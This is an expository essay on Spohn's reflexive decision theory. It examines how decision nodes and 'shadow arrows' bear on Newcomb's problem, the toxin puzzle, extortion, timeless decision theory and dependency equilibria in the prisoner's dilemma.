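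Spohn uses the search for his lost glasses to show why decision nodes are needed. The ideal plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. An agent can make its acts depend only on what it knows, and what it knows is part of its state of mind. Any plan it can carry out therefore works through a decision node. People also explain and predict one another's acts by citing beliefs and desires, and Spohn sees no reason why they shouldn't explain and predict their own acts the same way.

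A *reflexive decision model* is a causal model in which the agent represents its own decision nodes as well as its acts and outside events. Each act has exactly one parent, a decision node, and each decision node causes at least one act. Spohn deliberately allows a decision to settle several acts, to come long before them, and to have effects that don't pass through any act.

His argument depends on the last of these, which is plausible enough, since people read each other's intentions from faces and gestures. Spohn observes elsewhere that our states of mind affect the natural world almost entirely through our acts, but affect other people in many other ways. Kavka's brain scanner is an artificial example of a state of mind having an effect without an act.

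Each act gets only one decision node because the model represents how things look to the agent when she decides. If she already expected to decide again later, she wouldn't have decided yet. People do still change their minds. Spohn imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry her fiancé and two weeks later, just as firmly, no longer wants to. An observer would count two decisions, but she didn't expect the second when she made the first.

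This also rules out the trick of deciding on one box in Newcomb's problem and then taking both. The trick would be worth 901,000 with a 90% accurate predictor who reads decisions, but an agent that plans to do this has really decided to take both boxes, and the predictor will read that decision.

### Two explanations of the predictor's success

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, something must explain the correlation between predictions and acts. The act can't influence an earlier prediction, and the prediction can't influence the act because the agent knows nothing about it, so the two must have a common cause.

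In Eells's graph, the common cause is some unknown factor *X*, perhaps a character trait. *X* has one arrow to the prediction and another to the agent's decision, which causes the act.

This graph underlies Eells's argument that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its act. Those beliefs and desires make up the decision state, which is the act's only direct cause in the graph, so by the Markov condition it *screens off* the act from the prediction.

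Suppose, for example, that *X* comes in two equally common versions, that the predictor always detects which version a person has, and that nine people in ten decide as their version inclines them. An onlooker will then see 90% of one-boxers get the million, compared with 10% of two-boxers. But an agent that knows it is in the state that leads to two-boxing has a credence of 0.1 in the million whichever act it considers. It values one-boxing at 100,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. An agent in the other state would value them at 900,000 and 901,000, so both agents should take both boxes.

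Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, defended evidential theory and wanted it to give the same advice as causal theory in such cases. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks the biggest gap in Eells's argument is that it doesn't explain where the agent's beliefs and desires come from, or whether they are those held before or after deliberating. Eells and Sober (2022), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend evidential theory using assumptions about rational deliberation, without assuming that the common cause makes its effects independent of each other.

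Spohn makes what he calls a "shamefully simple" change to this graph. He removes *X* and makes the decision itself the common cause, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. All the arrows run forward in time, as long as the agent decides before the predictor gathers its evidence. Deciding on one box then gives the agent a 90% chance of the million, and deciding on both gives a 10% chance.

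| Graph | Source of the correlation | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with credence *p* in the million | Left out | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 |
| Eells's, for an agent that knows it is inclined to take both | An unknown factor causes the decision and the prediction | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Spohn's | The decision causes the act and the prediction | 900,000 | 101,000 |

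The figures for Spohn's graph are the same as those for binding before the evidence date, because in both cases the agent does something early that the predictor then detects. The same goes for extortion if the victim decides how to respond to threats before the threatener gathers its evidence.

Which graph is right depends on how the predictor works. Spohn argued in 2003 that an agent who expects to choose rationally should assume that the predictor expects this too. A predictor who went by the shape of people's noses could have been right so often only by luck. But a predictor who understands how an agent reasons could also work out the agent's decision in advance from the agent's character, and then Eells's graph applies. Spohn accepted this possibility in 2003 and claimed only that agents *may* see their situation in terms of his graph. By 2012 he argued that causal theorists *should*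 take one box, because a rational agent may have been committed to doing so all along. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

### Removing the decision node

The calculation above compares decisions, but decision theory is usually about acts. Spohn wants to show that the reflexive model and an ordinary graph of acts and occurrences can represent the same choice. To do this, he needs a way to remove the decision node from the graph.

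Spohn starts from a general rule for deleting a variable *C* from a graph. In the two cases that matter here, the rule adds an arrow. If *A* influenced *B* through *C*, the arrow goes from *A* to *B*. If *C* was a common cause of *A* and *B*, it goes from the earlier of the two to the later. Spohn proves that, for almost all assignments of probability, the smaller graph correctly represents the dependencies among the remaining variables. When we add the missing variables back, an arrow in the smaller graph may therefore turn out to represent a direct influence, an indirect one, or the effect of a common cause.

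These rules lead back to two-boxing when applied to Spohn's own Newcomb graph. In that graph, the decision is a common cause of Tuesday's prediction and Wednesday's act, so deleting the decision leaves an arrow from the prediction to the act. Truncation then removes that arrow because it points into an act, and the result is the standard graph.

Spohn therefore changes the rule. His *truncated reduction* works like this:

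1. Delete the decision node and all its arrows.
2. Draw an arrow from each of the decision's causes to each of its effects, other than the acts it settled.
3. Draw an arrow from each act it settled to each of its other effects, even those that happened before the act.

The acts now have no parents, as the second principle requires. In Newcomb's problem, step 3 produces an arrow from Wednesday's act to Tuesday's prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" and denies that it stands for backward causation. Step 3 draws an arrow only between two effects of the same decision, so the shadow arrow means that the act and the prediction have that decision as a common cause. When we put the decision back, all the arrows run forward in time again.

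A second side effect of the decision makes the reason for the change easier to see. Suppose a scanner detects the decision on Tuesday, the agent acts on Wednesday, and the decision makes the agent blush on Thursday. The usual rule draws an arrow from the scan to the act and another from the act to the blush. Truncation removes the first arrow and keeps the second. The agent would treat its act as relevant to the blush but not to the scan, although both are side effects of the decision and differ only in their dates. Spohn thinks the date shouldn't matter, so he draws both arrows from the act.

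Removing both arrows would also treat the scan and the blush alike, which is a reasonable aim. A standard causal agent would remove both, because what it does on Wednesday causes neither the scan nor the blush. Spohn objects that the graph would then no longer show that the act and the side effects have a common cause. But this matters only if the agent should use that information in choosing an act, which is the point in dispute. The better support for his rule is the claim that the agent really chooses the decision, along with everything the decision causes.

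MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that this claim can change which boxes an agent takes. Their Newcomb graph resembles Barnett's, with a node for the agent's decision rule in place of the policy. A standard causal agent can accept this graph and still take both boxes, because it intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. An agent that intervenes on the rule instead takes one box.

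Spohn's graph leaves the same choice open. If *d* is the decision and *a* the act, the two methods give these probabilities that the box is full:

$$\text{ordinary truncation: }\sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{full}\mid d)\qquad\qquad \text{truncated reduction: }P(\text{full}\mid a)$$

The first probability is the same for both acts, so the agent should take both boxes. The second probability is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, so the agent should take only one.

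### What the agent knows about its own decision

Spohn also requires that an agent know its present decision state with certainty, a condition he takes from Eells. This seems to cause a problem, because the decision screens off the act from the prediction in Spohn's graph too. An agent certain that it has decided on one box has a credence of 0.9 in the million whatever it then does, so it would expect 1,000 more from taking both boxes.

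Spohn avoids this by restricting what the agent uses to choose. The truncated reduction leaves out the agent's certainty about its own state and everything that follows from it, including its credences about the act it is deciding on. Spohn's reason is that the beliefs and desires that make up the decision state already determine which act is best, so this self-knowledge doesn't help. In the full model, an agent can therefore have credences about its own acts without using them to choose.

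Spohn mentions a related technical problem in the 2003 paper. If the agent is certain that it has decided on one box and will act accordingly, it gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so its credence in the million conditional on two-boxing is undefined. The usual solution is to give two-boxing a tiny probability and take the limit as that probability approaches zero.

Here, the result depends on why the agent might take both boxes. If there is a tiny chance that it decided to take both, its credence in the million given two-boxing is 0.1, as Spohn needs. But if there is a tiny chance that it will decide to take one box and then take both, that credence is 0.9, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, 901,000 to 900,000. Another of Spohn's conditions rules out the second possibility by giving zero probability to any act that is irrational in the agent's decision state. His result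 therefore assumes that a rational agent never abandons its decision to take one box.

Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each involve one decision and one act, so ordinary maximisation of expected utility is enough once the agent has the right graph. In 2012 Spohn left open the rule for longer sequences of decisions, and has since proposed reflective choice.

### The toxin puzzle with an early and a late decision

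Spohn considers the toxin puzzle the more convincing case for his view. The case depends on when the agent makes the decision that causes it to drink or abstain.

If the agent decides in the afternoon, the midnight reading has already happened, and the decision does not cause it. The agent therefore decides not to drink, as a standard causal agent does.

If the agent decides before midnight, the decision causes both the reading and the later act. Deciding to drink is then worth 9,500, the same figure a resolute chooser reaches, so the agent decides to drink and wins the prize. The next day it drinks without reconsidering. When we remove the decision node, a shadow arrow runs from drinking back to the midnight reading, and the agent again values drinking at 9,500.

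Spohn thinks the early version is the right one, because the offer asks for a decision by midnight. The decision has to be real, which includes intending not to reconsider. In the 2003 paper, Spohn says that an agent doesn't qualify if it leaves open the slightest possibility of reconsidering, or even hopes that its body will refuse the toxin. But an agent that fully intends to drink the toxin and then can't swallow it still deserves the prize.

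He calls the ability to stay decided "commitment power". Taking one box takes very little of it, and drinking the toxin takes more. Resisting the Sirens would take a superhuman amount, so Ulysses was wise to have himself tied to the mast.

Spohn also holds that the agent can choose when to decide, and should pick the time that gives it the higher expected utility. His models don't represent that choice, since they take the time of the decision as given. On this view, McClennen's distinction between sophisticated and resolute choosers becomes one of timing, where the sophisticated chooser decides just before acting and the resolute chooser decides earlier.

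The early graph shows that deciding to drink would be worthwhile, but not that a rational agent can make that decision, which was Kavka's difficulty. Spohn answers that once the agent has decided, it has nothing left to consider the next day. This is a good answer for an agent that can avoid reconsidering. But an agent that can't help reconsidering in the afternoon will foresee this, and so can't really make the decision by midnight.

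### Three stories about smoking

Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show which correlations his theory takes into account. In the first, which is true, smoking causes cancer. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking.

To compare them, suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10, cancer is worth −1,000, and the chance of cancer is 0.3 if the relevant cause is present and 0.1 if it isn't. In the second story, the agent already has the desire, so its chance of cancer is higher. For simplicity, assume it is 0.3.

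| Story | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | Spohn's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | −290 | −100 | Don't smoke |
| A gene causes the desire and the cancer | −290 | −300 | Smoke |
| The desire itself causes cancer | −290 | −100 | Don't have the desire, and don't smoke |

The second story has the structure of Eells's graph, and Spohn gives the usual causal advice, as in the chewing gum case. The third has the structure of Spohn's own Newcomb graph, with the desire to smoke in place of the decision and cancer in place of the prediction.

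The third story also shows a problem with decision nodes, which include the agent's desires as well as its conclusion. Someone who craves a cigarette and decides not to have one still has the craving. If the craving causes the cancer, this person's chance of cancer stays at 0.3, and not smoking is worth −300. Spohn says that a rational agent who knew about the side effects wouldn't have the desire. That may be true of an overall preference for smoking, which can change when the agent learns its effects, but it isn't generally true of cravings. Likewise, deciding on one box helps only if the predictor responds to something that changes with the decision.

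Spohn's theory also has difficulty when the agent doesn't know about the gene and knows only that people who want to smoke are more likely to develop cancer later. If the gene is left out of the graph, the rule Spohn uses elsewhere for deleting a common cause adds an arrow from the desire to the cancer. The second story then has the same graph as the third, and his theory wrongly advises the agent not to smoke. A standard causal agent using this graph would cut the arrow from the desire to the act, see that smoking doesn't affect the risk, and smoke. In Newcomb's problem, too, an agent that relies on Spohn's graph must be confident that no unknown factor explains both its decision and the prediction.

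### Why Spohn calls the result causal

Spohn keeps both of his principles for the act the agent is currently deciding on. In the graph the agent uses to choose, that act has no parents and no probability. Acts the agent will decide on later may have probabilities, since the agent can predict those decisions. He also keeps the rule that whatever is causally independent of an act is probabilistically independent of it, but only by counting the arrows in a reduced graph as causal dependence. The act and the prediction remain correlated in his reduced graph, although he agrees that neither causes the other. A standard causal theorist would say this gives up the substance of the rule.

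Spohn still calls his theory causal, for three reasons. First, two-boxing can't define causal decision theory, because Eells's evidential agent also takes both boxes. Second, Spohn's advice about the smoking gene shows that he doesn't give weight to all evidence. Evidence about something the act doesn't cause counts only when the decision itself is the common cause of both. Third, every arrow in the full reflexive model stands for ordinary causation.

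Schwarz doubts that an agent in Newcomb's problem can treat its decision as an uncaused intervention, because the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides. He therefore finds it hard to see how theories based on interventions can recommend two-boxing. If he is right, causal graphs don't automatically support the standard view, but it doesn't follow that the agent should evaluate its decision instead of its act.

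Spohn's theory has the best claim to be causal at the time of the decision. If an agent has yet to decide and the predictor will read its decision, the ordinary causal rule gives the agent reason to decide on one box. The shadow arrow matters only when the agent evaluates the act separately from the decision, and a standard causal agent standing in front of the boxes on Wednesday will say that nothing it does now can affect Tuesday's prediction.

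## Was the decision made early enough, and would a standard causal agent adopt the theory?

Spohn's argument for taking one box works only if the agent has decided by Tuesday, when the predictor looks. But in the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the boxes when standing in front of them.

### Discovering a commitment

Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He argues that an agent that starts deliberating on Wednesday needn't be making its decision then. It may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and deliberating only reveals the commitment. The predictor could then have detected it on Tuesday by observing how consistently rational the agent was. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed to something you have never thought about, but he compares it to having beliefs you have never thought about. You probably already believed that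 polar bears don't live in Africa, even if you had never considered the question.

The comparison fits many everyday decisions. Someone who hasn't smoked for twenty years doesn't decide afresh when a stranger offers a cigarette. But the answer about polar bears follows from other things a person already believes, and it is much less clear that "take one box" follows from what an agent already believes and wants. An agent that wants money and applies the standard causal rule has also had a settled answer to Newcomb's problem all along, which is to take both boxes.

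Spohn says that the agent is committed to one box "simply by being rational". This looks circular, because on his own theory deciding on one box is rational only if the decision comes before the evidence date. So we can't use the agent's rationality to prove that the decision came early.

He could answer that an agent must have some standing disposition, and that a disposition to one-box is worth 900,000 while a disposition to two-box is worth 101,000. Schwarz reads him this way, as advising everyone to bind themselves to one-boxing before they know whether they will face the problem. Newcomb's Revenge is an objection to this advice, because an agent that has never heard of Newcomb's predictor or the demon has little reason to expect one rather than the other.

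Spohn's requirement that agents be certain of their own decision state causes another difficulty. Someone who had never heard of the predictor may have had a character that would lead them to one-box, but they could hardly have known they had decided to take one box. Spohn could relax the requirement to accept unreflective knowledge, like the belief about polar bears, but then an early decision would be hard to distinguish from any other lasting trait that eventually leads to a decision.

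### Three agents in front of the boxes

Suppose a 90% accurate predictor examines three people on Tuesday, and each chooses on Wednesday. Ruth has firmly intended for years to take one box if anyone makes her this offer. Ivan is a two-boxer when he is examined, but that night he reads Spohn's paper and resolves to take one box. The predictor could not have foreseen this from anything about him on Tuesday. Nora does the same as Ivan, but the predictor knew that she would read the paper and how she would react.

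Spohn's graph describes Ruth's situation correctly, since her decision caused the prediction and will also cause her act. Deciding on one box was worth 900,000 to her and deciding on both was worth 101,000, so under his theory she takes one box. A standard causal agent would have formed the same intention years ago if it could. But if Ruth made a new decision on Wednesday using the standard rule, she would value one box at 900,000 and both at 901,000, and she would take both.

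Ivan made his new decision after the examination, so it did not cause the prediction, and the two have no common cause. Removing that decision from the graph therefore leaves no shadow arrow from his act to the prediction. His credence that the million is in the box should be 0.1, so taking one box has an expected value of 100,000 and taking both has an expected value of 101,000. He should take both boxes according to Spohn's theory and standard causal theory. If Ivan takes only one box because he found the paper persuasive, he has used a graph that is correct for Ruth but not for him.

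Nora's graph is the one Eells drew. Something about her on Tuesday, such as her openness to argument, caused both the prediction and her later decision. The smoking gene has the same structure, and Spohn advises people with the gene to smoke. By the same reasoning, Nora should take both boxes. While she intends to take one, she values one box at 900,000 and both at 901,000. If she then takes both, a predictor who foresaw all her reasoning will probably have left out the million. If she sticks with one box, she will probably get the million, but she won't be following Spohn's theory as applied to her true graph.

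| Agent | What the prediction depended on | Credence in the million | Spohn's advice | Standard causal advice on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The decision she still acts on | 0.9 | One box | Both boxes |
| Ivan | An intention he has since dropped | 0.1 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Nora | Traits that also led to her new decision | 0.9 while she intends to take one | Both boxes | Both boxes |

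Spohn could reply that Nora was a one-boxer all along and only seemed to be a two-boxer. He says that a predictor could tell real from apparent commitment. But on Tuesday Nora sincerely intended to take both boxes, and the intention that causes her act is the one she formed that night. If her openness to persuasion counts as an early decision because it led to a later one, then a gene that leads people to want to smoke does too, and Spohn would have to advise those people not to smoke.

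In these cases, Spohn's theory recommends one box if the predictor examines the agent after she has decided, but both boxes if the examination comes earlier. A predictor who works from an embryo's DNA examines everybody before they decide, so everybody is in Nora's position. In the terms of the test, the theory moves the date of the commitment to the time of the decision.

The University of Konstanz describes Spohn's project on reflexive decision theory as including an account of "commissive rationality", which covers the choice between committing early and deciding as late as possible. Letting agents choose when to decide doesn't avoid this problem, because they make that choice at a particular time too. On Wednesday, Ivan can decide now or later, but he can't choose to have decided on Monday. In his outline of the project, Spohn says that commitment consists in letting others see that one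 is determined early on, which implies that the others must still be looking.

Barnett believes that Spohn's theory is equivalent to policy-based causal theory, except perhaps over whether agents should ignore what they have seen. Nora's case seems to be another exception. On Barnett's theory, her policy goes back to the earliest physical thing that implemented her decision procedure, and the predictor had access to it on Tuesday, so she should take one box. The two theories agree about her only if Spohn accepts that her character on Tuesday already amounted to a decision.

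### The same changes of mind under a threat

Suppose Ivan and Nora were both payers on Tuesday, when a 99% accurate threatener gathered its evidence. That night they both resolve to refuse all threats. On Wednesday each receives a letter from the threatener, which has already committed itself.

The threatener couldn't foresee Ivan's change, so it expected him to pay and made the threat. His new decision didn't cause the threat and can't remove it. On Spohn's theory, as on the standard one, he should pay the 100 rather than lose 1,000.

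Nora's letter is more surprising, because a threatener who foresees that someone will become a refuser normally leaves them alone, and makes a mistake about only one such person in a hundred. Either it made that mistake about Nora, or it foresaw that she would give in when the letter came. Her graph is still Eells's, and she now knows for certain that the threat exists, so both theories advise her to pay. If she does, the threatener may have made no mistake. Only a resolve to refuse even after reading the letter would have protected her, and neither theory gives her a reason to have that resolve on Wednesday.

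A threat that the victim has already seen is a problem even for someone like Ruth. Suppose she decided years ago to refuse, and the threatener misread her. Spohn's graph describes her correctly, but the correlation between refusing and not being threatened no longer helps, because she already has the letter. If she used his graph to recalculate, she would get −1,000 for refusing and −100 for paying. She refuses only because she decided earlier and doesn't recalculate. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the opaque box hides the outcome, so a shadow arrow can still favour one-boxing on Wednesday.

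### Would a standard causal agent switch?

Suppose that on Monday a standard causal agent can rewrite itself and considers adopting Spohn's conclusion in its broad form, as a rule to take one box in Newcomb's problem however late it learns about the boxes. As with any one-boxing rule that has no cutoff date, the agent gains money with predictors who have not yet examined it and loses 1,000 with each one who already has.

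The agent can do better by adopting a restricted copy of the rule, which takes one box only if the evidence date falls after Monday. If the agent expects to meet *n* predictors who have yet to look and *m* who have already looked, it gains 799,000*n* − 1,000*m* from the broad rule and 799,000*n* from the restricted copy. In extortion, with a 99% accurate threatener, becoming a refuser saves the agent 89 for each threatener who has yet to look. For each one who has already looked and found a payer, becoming a refuser costs 900 if a threat comes, which happens in 99% of cases, so the average cost is 891.

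Spohn's theory already includes this restriction if the agent draws its graphs correctly, as Ivan's case shows. A standard causal agent could therefore adopt the theory in that strict form and do no better or worse in old cases. It would reject the claim that it had been committed all along, because acting on that claim means treating a decision it makes this week as if the predictor had seen it last week.

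Yudkowsky discusses a similar rewriting. His causal agent considers a new rule, which is to choose whatever has the best effects except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes only the opaque box. An agent that thinks about the problem in advance prefers this rule to its present one, though he adds that it might prefer some third rule to either. It would prefer a third rule that limits the exception to predictions made after the date the agent adopts the rule.

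Yudkowsky thinks an agent whose choices depend on dates in this way is making a mistake, and supports this with a reversed version of the puzzle called Newcomb's Soda. A clinical trial gives you one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. You then choose an ice cream. The trial pays $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the chocolate soda and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla, and 90% of the people who choose each flavour drank the matching soda.

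An evidential agent eats chocolate, because it values chocolate at 900,000 and vanilla at 101,000. Before the trial, however, it would commit itself to vanilla, valuing vanilla at 501,000 and chocolate at 500,000, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. The agent could explain that the same decision provides different evidence at different times. Yudkowsky argues that if this doesn't excuse the evidential agent, then the causal agent isn't excused by explaining that the same decision has different effects at different times.

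A causal agent won't accept the comparison, since it counts effects as a reason to act but not news. The soda case therefore does little to persuade a causal theorist that dates don't matter. It does separate Spohn's theory from evidential theory. The soda causes the decision and not the other way round, so Spohn's agent eats vanilla no matter when it decides.

The cutoff may not matter in practice. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post on a forum where many people favour functional decision theory, urges readers to make one "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It claims that predictions made before then pose almost no problem for people, because nobody has been modelling their past selves in enough detail to matter.

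At least for a causal agent, the timing of the prediction matters, not its level of detail. One-boxing costs 1,000 whenever the box's contents were fixed before the commitment, whether the predictor used a brain scan or a hunch. The post would be right if no predictions from before the commitment were still outstanding, but then the broad and restricted commitments would lead to the same acts, and a causal agent would have no reason to prefer the broad one. Most people probably face very few old predictions with payoffs like these. Software is more likely to face them, because someone may have a copy of its original code, as the researcher does in the Retro Blackmail Problem.

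### When the agent can't date the evidence

The restricted copy is useless if the agent can't tell when the predictor looked. Suppose that on Monday it has to choose one rule for all such cases. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence date falls after Monday, and let *a* be the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor has yet to look, being a one-boxer is worth (2*a* − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 more than being a two-boxer. If the predictor has already looked, it is worth 1,000 less. Averaging the two, the agent should make itself a one-boxer when

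$$q\,(2a-1)\times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000$$

*q* must exceed 0.00125 (one chance in 800) at 90% accuracy, and 0.005 (one chance in 200) at 60% accuracy. A standard causal agent that is even slightly unsure of the dates will therefore adopt a rule that makes it take one box in some cases where the predictor looked long before Monday.

This agent is pooling, which means it applies one rule to a mixed group of cases because it can't sort them. It still has no reason to one-box in a case it knows is old. All of the gain comes from the new cases, and the agent accepts a loss of 1,000 in each old one to get it. If someone offered to stamp each box with the date of the examination, this agent would pay up to 1,000 × (1 − *q*) per case for the stamps and go back to taking both boxes whenever the stamp was old, whereas an agent that saw a reason to one-box in old cases would have no use for the stamps.

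The agent also has to bind itself on Monday. If it applied the standard rule again on Wednesday, it would know that the predictor had already finished, so it would take both boxes whatever the value of *q*.

In extortion, pooling helps much less. With a 99% accurate threatener, being a refuser saves 89 in a new case and costs 891 in an old one, so the agent should refuse undated threats only if *q* is above about 0.91. If *q* is 0.95, refusing is the better rule, with an expected loss of 59 per threatener against 99 for paying. But threateners with new evidence rarely threaten a refuser, so about 84% of the threats the agent receives will come from threateners who looked before Monday, and refusing those saves nothing. A threatener with old evidence would also want to prove how old it is, since a victim who believes the proof and follows the restricted copy will pay.

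In Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky describes, when the predictor acts depends on the agent's choice. The predictor fills or empties the opaque box either before the agent chooses or just afterwards, about half the time each. If the agent knows only this, even an unbound causal agent takes one box, because there is an even chance that its act will cause the million to appear. The expected value of one-boxing is 499,000 higher than that of two-boxing. But a second predictor, who has never been wrong, now announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the first predictor has already moved.

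The agent prefers to take one box only while it thinks the contents may still be open to influence. The more confident it is that it will take one box, the more likely it thinks it is that the contents are already settled, which is a reason to take both. If *y* is its credence that it will take one box, the advantage of one-boxing is 1,000,000 × (1 − *y*) − 1,000, which falls to zero at *y* = 0.999. An agent that deliberates to equilibrium therefore ends up almost sure that it will take one box, but indifferent between taking one and taking both.

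Uncertainty about dates also differs from uncertainty about whether one is the real agent or the predictor's simulation, because a simulated agent's choice would help cause the prediction.

### Can the agent reopen its decision?

Ruth's case depends on her not reconsidering her decision from scratch on Wednesday. A critic will say that she can always do so, because both boxes are in front of her, both options are open, and the resolution she made years ago is just one more fact for her to take into account.

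Spohn answers that someone who expects to decide again later hasn't decided yet. That seems right about what deciding is, but it makes deciding early harder. A standard causal agent knows on Monday that it will apply its rule afresh on Wednesday, so by Spohn's standard it hasn't decided on Monday to take one box, even if it would like to. To decide on Monday, it first has to change itself so that it won't reconsider on Wednesday.

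The condition also applies only to what the agent expects, and the predictor may know better. If the predictor foresees that the agent's sincere resolve will fail on Wednesday, it will leave the box empty, and the graph the agent based its resolve on will have been false.

In Spohn's defence, a resolve can be worth making even if the agent might break it. Suppose the predictor forecasts the final act with 90% accuracy, and let *r* be the chance that the agent reopens the question and takes both boxes. The resolve is then worth 900,000 × (1 − *r*) + 101,000*r*. If the agent reopens the question half the time, that comes to 500,500, compared with 101,000 for an agent that makes no resolve. Spohn's demand that a decided agent exclude the slightest possibility of reconsidering is therefore stricter than these payoffs require. But an agent that always applies the standard rule afresh has an *r*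 of 1, so its resolve is worth no more than making none.

People's ability to keep resolutions is weak evidence about Newcomb's problem. The *commitment theory* post gives the example of telling yourself to get up early and then getting up, although you don't feel like it in the morning. In the morning you usually still have a good reason to get up, and the resolution helps you act on it, whereas on Wednesday the agent has no remaining causal reason to leave the 1,000 behind.

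The post's hardest case has no such remaining reason either. Someone alone at the end of the universe can see a live bomb in the left box, and knows that taking the right box means only a few hours of cleaning. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it expected the person to take the right box. A person who has made the great commitment takes the left box and burns to death. In the post, this person reaches for the right box but can't take it, partly because they would hate themselves for betraying their earlier self.

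That detail suggests another way a resolve might hold. If breaking it would make the agent miserable, the misery is an effect of taking both boxes, and a standard causal agent already takes it into account. If the misery is worse than losing 1,000, the agent takes one box on Wednesday without any new theory. Schwarz, answering a reader, similarly points out that real people care about integrity and doing the right thing as well as money. But acquiring such a conscience is a form of binding, and a causal agent has a reason to acquire one only before the predictor looks.

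Schwarz and Spohn could agree about everything Ruth does and disagree only about whether to call her act on Wednesday a rational choice. Neither description helps Ivan, who has to choose and hasn't yet made a decision that the predictor could have seen.

### Decisions and computations

The objection that Spohn's theory is no longer causal has force only if Ruth uses a shadow arrow on Wednesday. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also adds a node to a causal graph, and comparing the two theories shows how much of the causal picture Spohn has kept.

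Spohn's extra node is an event in somebody's mind that happens at a particular time. Yudkowsky's node represents the output of the computation that the agent carries out when deliberating, much like the function in functional decision theory. This abstract computation doesn't happen at a particular time, so an agent can't be too late to choose its output.

The theories agree that Ruth should take one box. They also agree about chewing gum when a gene causes throat abscesses, since the gene doesn't depend on the agent's decision or its computation. Finally, they agree that Ivan should take both boxes. The predictor modelled how he reasoned on Tuesday, and he now reasons differently, so his present computation has no bearing on the prediction.

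Timeless decision theory and Spohn's theory can disagree about Nora. If the predictor foresaw her change by working through the reasoning she would go through on Wednesday, it ran the same computation she is running now. Timeless decision theory then values one box at 900,000 and both at 101,000, so it advises taking one. If the predictor relied on a cruder sign, such as the journals she subscribes to, there is no such link, and the theory advises taking both. Spohn's theory advises taking both in either case, because her decision came after the examination.

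So Spohn keeps ordinary causation in his full graph, and Nora doesn't get the million. She gets it under Yudkowsky's theory, but that theory links her reasoning on Wednesday to the predictor's on Tuesday because they are the same computation, and neither causes the other. Yudkowsky calls his theory an extension of causal decision networks and says that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". Nora's problem isn't in that class, because its evidence date has already passed.

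## Can two agents' choices depend on each other when neither causes the other?

So far, only one party has had a choice to make, and the predictor or threatener has just been right a certain percentage of the time. But a threatener is also an agent, who decides whether to make a threat by considering what the victim will do. Game theorists study such situations, and they normally assume that players who can't influence each other should treat each other's choices as statistically independent. Spohn rejects this assumption. He argues that two people's choices can be correlated because of their shared past, and that rational players can act on the correlation without believing that either choice causes the other.

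His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Ann and Bob, partners in crime, sit in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, so a standard causal agent defects for the same reason that it takes both boxes. Two such agents get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

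### Nash, correlated and dependency equilibria

In an equilibrium, no player has a reason to do something else. The definitions below differ in what Ann believes about Bob when she considers an alternative. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that Ann does *a* and Bob does *b*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be Ann's payoff. For every act *a* that Ann performs with positive probability, and every alternative *a*′, the conditions are:

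$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Nash:}\quad & \sum_b p(b)\,u(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b p(b)\,u(a',b)\\
\text{Correlated:}\quad & \sum_b p(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b p(b\mid a)\,u(a',b)\\
\text{Dependency:}\quad & \sum_b p(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)\;\ge\;\sum_b p(b\mid a')\,u(a',b)
\end{aligned}$$

The matching condition must hold for Bob, and a Nash equilibrium also requires the two choices to be independent.

The economist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibria in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of acts at random and privately tells each of two players, Ann and Bob, only their own part. Ann can infer something about Bob's instruction from hers, but if she considers disobeying, she assumes that Bob will still follow his. In a dependency equilibrium, she evaluates each of her acts using different beliefs about what Bob will do. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, describes Aumann's players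 as breaking the dependence between their acts when they optimise, and players in a dependency equilibrium as optimising while keeping it.

The type of equilibrium can make a large difference to the players' payoffs. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) describes a game where two players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. When both players have the same expected payoff, each can get at most about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

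In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, and this is also the only correlated equilibrium. But there are infinitely many dependency equilibria. One family has these probabilities, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 1:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
| Ann defects | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

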